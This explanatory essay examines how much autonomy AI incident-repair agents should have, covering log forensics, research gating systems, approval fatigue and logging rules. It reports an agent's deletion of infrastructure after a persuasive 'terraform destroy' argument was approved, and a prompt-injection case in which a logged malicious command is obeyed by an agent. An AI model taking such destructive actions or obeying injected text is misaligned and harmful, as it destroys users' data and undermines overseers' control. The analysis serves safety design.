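A search read the index at 01:42. If it read the files themselves and not a copy in memory, the agent's deletion at 01:35 didn't remove the index, although it looks like the cause. The audit log has no deletions after 02:05. If the log also covers this type of operation, the files disappeared between 01:42 and 02:05.

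This conclusion holds only if the two systems' clocks roughly agree. If the clock behind the request trace ran ten minutes fast, the search took place at 01:32, before the agent's deletion. The investigator can estimate the difference between the clocks from an event that both systems recorded. If the same request appears at 01:10:00 in one log and 01:10:04 in the other, the clocks differ by roughly four seconds, which is too little to change the order of events seven minutes apart. The order of two events one second apart would remain uncertain.

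Because of the gap, the investigator can't draw any conclusion that depends on the audit log being complete. She can't conclude that nobody else touched the files, that the agent did nothing more after 01:35, or that the first change after 02:05 was the first of the night. The traces have a similar limit if the system keeps only a sample. The trace from 01:42 is good evidence that the index existed then, but the absence of traces from 01:50 wouldn't show that searches had stopped.

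An entry also doesn't record what happened afterwards. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev found an event confirming that AWS had made a backup at 2 AM. The event was correct, but it didn't show whether the backup still existed at 11 PM.

Other sources may supply some of the missing information. If a graph shows storage use falling by 40 GB at 01:51, the investigator knows when the files were deleted but not who or what deleted them. Access records from the storage system might identify the account. If no such record exists, the incident review should list the actor as unknown. If the review names the agent because it was active that night, the team could restrict the agent's permissions while the script or person that deleted the files can still do it again.

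## How much an automated system should be allowed to change alone

Some damage cannot be undone, so a team has to decide beforehand which repairs software may make without asking anyone. But the fault continues while the software waits for a person.

### What a faster repair is worth

An availability target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of complete outage in a 30-day month, and a target of 99.99% allows about 4. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the alert, one outage at night uses about a third of the first allowance and more than three times the second. Some faults also spread faster than an engineer can read the alert, for example when retries from one slow service overload the next. Engineers who don't have to get up for routine restarts are also more alert for the incidents that need them.

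The published figures for AI tools provide little evidence about unattended repair. AWS reports that customers and partners who tried its DevOps Agent in preview saw repair times fall by up to 75% and found 94% of its root causes accurate. AWS sells the agent, and "up to" describes the best result, not the average. The agent investigated problems and recommended fixes, but people still had to write and deploy them.

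A larger improvement came from a company that doesn't let AI act alone. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops* (2026), the game publisher Krafton cut its mean repair time by 81%, from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Krafton engineer Junghun Kim credited the company's response process, which gives responders details such as the code's owner and the incident's severity. He said that AI still makes wrong judgments during incidents, and that actions that are hard to roll back are too risky. Kim was speaking at a conference run by Datadog, which sells AI agents for this work, so his caution went against his host's interest. Krafton's incidents also fell from 107 in 2024 to 24 in the first months of 2026, so the two repair times may cover different kinds of fault.

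The main argument against unattended repair is that a wrong action is just as fast as a right one. In the AWS outage, automatic failover removed healthy capacity until engineers switched it off. Whether to take that risk depends on the action. Suppose acting at once saves $G$ minutes of outage if the repair is right and adds $L$ minutes if it is wrong. Acting alone pays off on average when the probability $p$ that the repair is right satisfies

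$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

With $G = 15$, a restart that loses 5 minutes when it is wrong needs to be right only 25% of the time. Rebuilding a database, which causes 24 hours of outage when it is wrong, needs to be right 99% of the time. The same diagnosis can therefore justify a restart but not a rebuild. For permanent data loss, $L$ can't sensibly be expressed in minutes.

### What the Kiro team withholds from its agent

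*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro. Somarouthu works on the team, and the agent runs on Kiro's own command-line program, so the August post also advertises Kiro.

When an alarm opens a ticket, a dispatcher starts a separate session of the agent. The agent opens the matching playbook from an index of 107, then queries logs and accounts to test competing explanations. Every claim it posts on the ticket links to the query that supports it. One alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from a model were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the on-call engineer then decided what to do.

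The team protects the AWS accounts by giving the agent read-only access, so it can't restart a service or change a setting there, and an engineer chooses the remedy. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, but that percentage alone would be weak evidence of safety, because 310 of every 10,000 calls would be something other than reads, and with write access a single one could delete a database.

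They don't protect against bad advice. Engineers' corrections go into a store of lessons that every later session receives, and Somarouthu admits that the software for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson could mislead many investigations without changing any infrastructure. Attackers can also exploit what the agent reads. In slides for the 2026 SREcon conference, Budichenko describes an attacker making an application log a malicious command, which the agent then reads and obeys. Read-only access would prevent the command from deleting anything, but the agent could still leak passwords or customer data it can see.

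Anthropic sets a similar limit. *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder to failed builds and deployments at Anthropic, and the setup kit the company offers to others creates a read-only agent. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, lets its agents do more. They turn an alert into a proposed code change without routine human help and tag the on-call engineer. A ticket records each handoff between agents, so a record of the work remains even if a step fails.

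### GuardedAct: trying a repair in a replica

A middle option between read-only access and full authority is to have software test each proposed repair and decide which ones need a person. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, GuardedAct. A language model proposes five types of repair: restarting a service, draining traffic from it, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the request rate, or rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct then tries each proposed repair in a replica made of stubs, simple programs that stand in for the real services and replay the last five minutes of telemetry.

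From the simulation, it calculates the blast radius of an action $a$:

$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

The sum covers every service $s$ within three steps of the target on the dependency map. The weight $w(s)$ is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the fraction of a simulated minute for which the service is degraded. A service is degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher.

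The second formula combines this with $r(a)$, a score for how easily someone can undo that type of action:

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,\bigl(1 - r(a)\bigr)$$

$RC$ is the rollback confidence, and $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. GuardedAct carries out an action alone if $RC$ is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person. Rearranging the formula gives the limit for each type:

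| Type of repair | Reversibility $r$ | Runs alone if its blast radius is |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | At most 73% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | At most 57% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Drain | 0.20 | At most 50% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Restart | 0.10 | At most 44% of $B_{\max}$ |

Two weaknesses follow from the arithmetic. A configuration rollback always passes, however many services it degrades in the simulation. Because $B_{\max}$ comes from the current proposals, a bad proposal can also make the others look safer. If a restart with a blast radius of 0.5 is the only candidate, its confidence is 0.10 and a person has to decide. If the model also proposes an action with a blast radius of 2, the restart's confidence rises to 0.78 and it runs without human approval. An absolute limit on the blast radius would fix both weaknesses.

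Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a 30-pod deployment of the social network from DeathStarBench, a set of sample applications for research. They injected five kinds of fault 100 times each.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Model limited to the five types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
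| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from limiting the model, before any simulation, to five types of action, none of which deletes data.

GuardedAct's 87.4% recovery rate includes repairs that needed a person. If each trial involved one action, GuardedAct handled at most 65% of the trials alone, so at least 22 points of that rate depended on human review. Cai and colleagues don't say who reviewed these actions or how long the reviews took. Recovery took about a minute on average, which is too short to wake a reviewer.

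The test results for the gate are also hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%, with only 5% of actions going to a person, but removing the gate altogether cut recovery by 14 to 20 points. Letting that last 5% through should not make such a large difference.

A replica shows only the effects its makers built into it. Cai and colleagues concede that theirs assumes a complete dependency map, and that a harmless-looking action on the wrong service can still pass. The simulation also lasts only one minute and measures response times, errors and throughput, so restarting the leaking payment service would look like a success even though the leak remains. The stubs hold no customer records, so the simulation cannot show whether a repair would corrupt those records.

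### Intervention under a risk limit

GuardedAct asks whether a proposed action is safe enough. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, also let the software decide whether to intervene at all. It can carry out a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that satisfies

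$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le \epsilon$$

The reward $r_t$ is 1 for a resolved incident, 0 for a partial fix or for calling in a person, and negative for a failed repair. The cost $c_t$ marks a false remediation, meaning a repair that fails or makes the incident worse. The factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and the operator sets the limit $\epsilon$.

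The cost is the same for every failed repair, so each action must also pass separate risk limits on how far its effects may spread, how likely a rollback is to fail, and how much five prediction models disagree about the outcome. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success, so a single score based on success would rate them the same. But the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

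If an action passes the earlier gates, a last gate weighs taking it automatically against calling a person, taking into account how busy the on-call engineers are. When they are busy and the diagnosis is clear, the system is more likely to act alone. This saves the engineers' attention, but a large incident also makes them busy, so the software may gain authority when they are least able to watch it.

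Dai and colleagues ran the system on Train Ticket, a sample booking application with 41 services, and injected 11 types of fault. Trying out repairs on a live service would be unsafe, so they trained the system on data from a simulated operator that sometimes acted at random.

| | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Sent to a person | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 138 s |
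| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 154 s |
| Risk limits, fixed threshold for calling a person | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% | 136 s |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 126 s |

The method exceeded the 10% limit they had set. Results varied by only about 0.3 points across five runs, so chance doesn't explain the excess. They describe the limit as control over behaviour, not a formal guarantee, because it depends on the training data covering the situations the software will encounter.

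The comparison with the runbook also makes the method look better than it is. Incidents that a person resolved count as successes, and the formula suggests that the false remediation rate covers all decisions, including those passed to a person. If so, the software acted alone in at most 63.5% of cases and made a false remediation in 11.2% of all cases, which means at least 17.6% of the repairs it carried out were false. That is close to the runbook's 18.3%, even though the software had passed the cases it rated riskier to a person.

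A repair counted as resolved if the metrics recovered within 60 seconds. As with GuardedAct, this test would miss most harm that builds up slowly.

### A claim of no critical incidents

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes agents that diagnose and repair network devices in production at a major cloud provider, without people approving each repair. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood failures on its own. He also reports that it made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers, and caused "zero critical incidents".

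The 90% resolution rate covers only failures that engineers already understood well, and Malik doesn't report what share of all incidents these are. If they made up 40%, the agents would resolve 36% of all incidents. The 5% figure counts unnecessary repairs but not wrong repairs of real faults. He also compares the agents' speed with that of people in general, although people still handle the unfamiliar failures, which probably take longer.

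Zero critical incidents is stronger evidence of a low incident rate when there have been more repairs, but the paper doesn't give the number of repairs and describes the period only as "multiple months". If each repair independently has a probability $p$ of causing a critical incident, the chance of seeing none in $n$ repairs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so rates up to that level remain plausible. After 300 repairs without a critical incident, the true rate could be as high as 1%, while after 30,000 it would probably be below 0.01%.

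Malik doesn't define "critical" or describe a search for unnoticed harm. The agents check each repair with health tests and watch for a relapse for some time afterwards. Harm that appears later, or that these tests don't measure, would count only if someone discovered it and linked it to the repair. He also reports that no action went beyond its predicted blast radius. If the system used the same dependency map to predict effects and to check them, it would miss effects on any component whose dependency was missing from the map.

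The design of Malik's system is more useful than its results. The system grants agents authority separately for each category of incident, based on measured performance, and withdraws it automatically if failures in that category rise. Failures with one type of router therefore don't stop the agents from handling another, and the agents lose permission even if the team hasn't noticed the problem.

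### From a sandbox to production authority

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by the setting of the evaluation, separately from how capable the system is.

| Grade | Evaluation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | Whether it works at all |
| E1 | Benchmark, including injected faults | How it handles faults that arise naturally |
| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | How it would do without hindsight, and what its actions would have changed |
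| E3 | User study or deployment | Whether outcomes improved |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | How far the result applies elsewhere |

GuardedAct and the risk-limited method fit E1. Malik's deployment had no comparison group, so it reaches E3 at most. Narya's randomised experiments on Azure servers come closest to meeting E4.

A high score at E1 can't replace the higher grades. Researchers who inject a fault know where it is, usually inject one at a time, and reset the system afterwards. Real faults overlap, and one repair may cause the next fault. Rare disasters are also unlikely to appear in a test of ordinary size. Even if none of GuardedAct's 500 trials had ended in disaster, a rate of 0.6% would remain plausible. At that rate, software that makes 200 repairs a day would average more than one disaster daily.

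Evidence also covers only the component tested. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a data collector that runs in production and feeds a diagnosis tested only offline. The diagnosis stays at the offline grade. Similarly, thousands of successful investigations by Kiro's agent would show that it can diagnose faults, but not that it can repair them.

They argue that each increase in an agent's authority needs matching evidence. A team considering letting an agent restart the payment service could first test it on last year's incidents. During live incidents, the agent could then propose restarts while engineers make their own decisions without seeing the proposals. If the proposals match the engineers' decisions often enough, the agent could restart a random half of the affected copies, with permission for only that action. A good result would support letting the agent restart this service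 on its own, but not letting it change the database.

### Human approval and its limits

Requiring approval for every change seems to avoid these problems only if the reviewer can tell a good repair from a bad one and has time to look. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

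Time pressure may affect whether people check automated changes as much as trust does. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* (2026) cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before submitting it. SonarSource, which commissioned the survey, sells code-checking tools, and reviewing code differs from approving a repair at night. Still, the survey suggests that distrust alone doesn't ensure that people check.

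A large number of approval requests makes careful review harder. If an agent proposes 200 repairs a day and GuardedAct's gate sends 35% of them to people, someone has to review 70, which takes seven hours at six minutes each. Reviewers will start to skim, especially if nearly every request turns out to be fine. Budichenko's slides call human approval something that "doesn't work" because of this approval fatigue, a practitioner's judgment that goes further than the evidence. Fatigue can also distort the measurements used to set an agent's authority. Malik counts how often people override agents when deciding whether to promote them. If tired reviewers approve everything, the override rate falls and the agents appear to deserve more freedom.

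Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Her skills fade because she seldom controls the process, yet she has to take over in unusual situations that demand more skill than routine work. Watching is also hard because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned from manual operation, which later generations won't have.

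Kiro's triage fits this description because the agent does the investigating. Engineers make the corrections that improve the agent, and many of them presumably learned by investigating incidents themselves. Eric Swanson, a reliability engineer quoted in TechTarget's report on the Datadog conference, fears that such tools will dull engineers' thinking. Neither his worry nor Budichenko's claim that senior engineers have already lost skills is a measurement. Bainbridge recommended regular practice on the real process or in a simulator. An operations team could have engineers diagnose one incident in ten without the agent, which would also give the team diagnoses to compare with the agent's.

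A common reply to these objections is to require approval only for changes that are irreversible or affect many services. If only 5 of the 200 daily repairs qualify, reviewing them takes half an hour a day, and an engineer who gets 5 serious requests is more likely to read them than one who gets 70 mixed ones. The earlier calculation of when the system should act alone supports the same division.

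The reply addresses fatigue better than automation bias. Grigorev had only one command to consider, `terraform destroy`, and he approved it because Claude's argument sounded logical. The approval screen should therefore list the affected resources using data from the control plane, not the agent's summary. The software also has to classify the action by the system's current state. Fifty small changes can add up to a large one, so the software needs a daily limit on total changes as well as the limit on each action.

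### Which rules require logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias.

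These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Most repair agents probably fall outside the high-risk group. Annex III of the 2024 Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and the recitals describe such components as protecting physical infrastructure, people or property. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. An agent that manages such alarms could qualify, while one that restarts a shop's search service would not. An agent that repairs a large cloud provider's DNS is harder to classify,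 because the infrastructure is critical but the agent's job is to keep a service available, not to protect anyone's safety.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle card data, matters sooner for a payment service. It applies to changes to production systems whether a person or a program makes them. Requirement 6.5.1 of version 4 calls for a documented reason, an assessment of the security impact, approval by an authorised person, tests, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. The requirement doesn't specify whether a policy approved months earlier counts as approval for each repair made under it, so a company should settle that with its assessor before it lets an agent act alone.

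Under Requirement 10.5.1, companies must keep audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately. CloudTrail's free 90-day history is too short to meet either this rule or the AI Act's six-month requirement, so a company that relies on it has to store the logs elsewhere.
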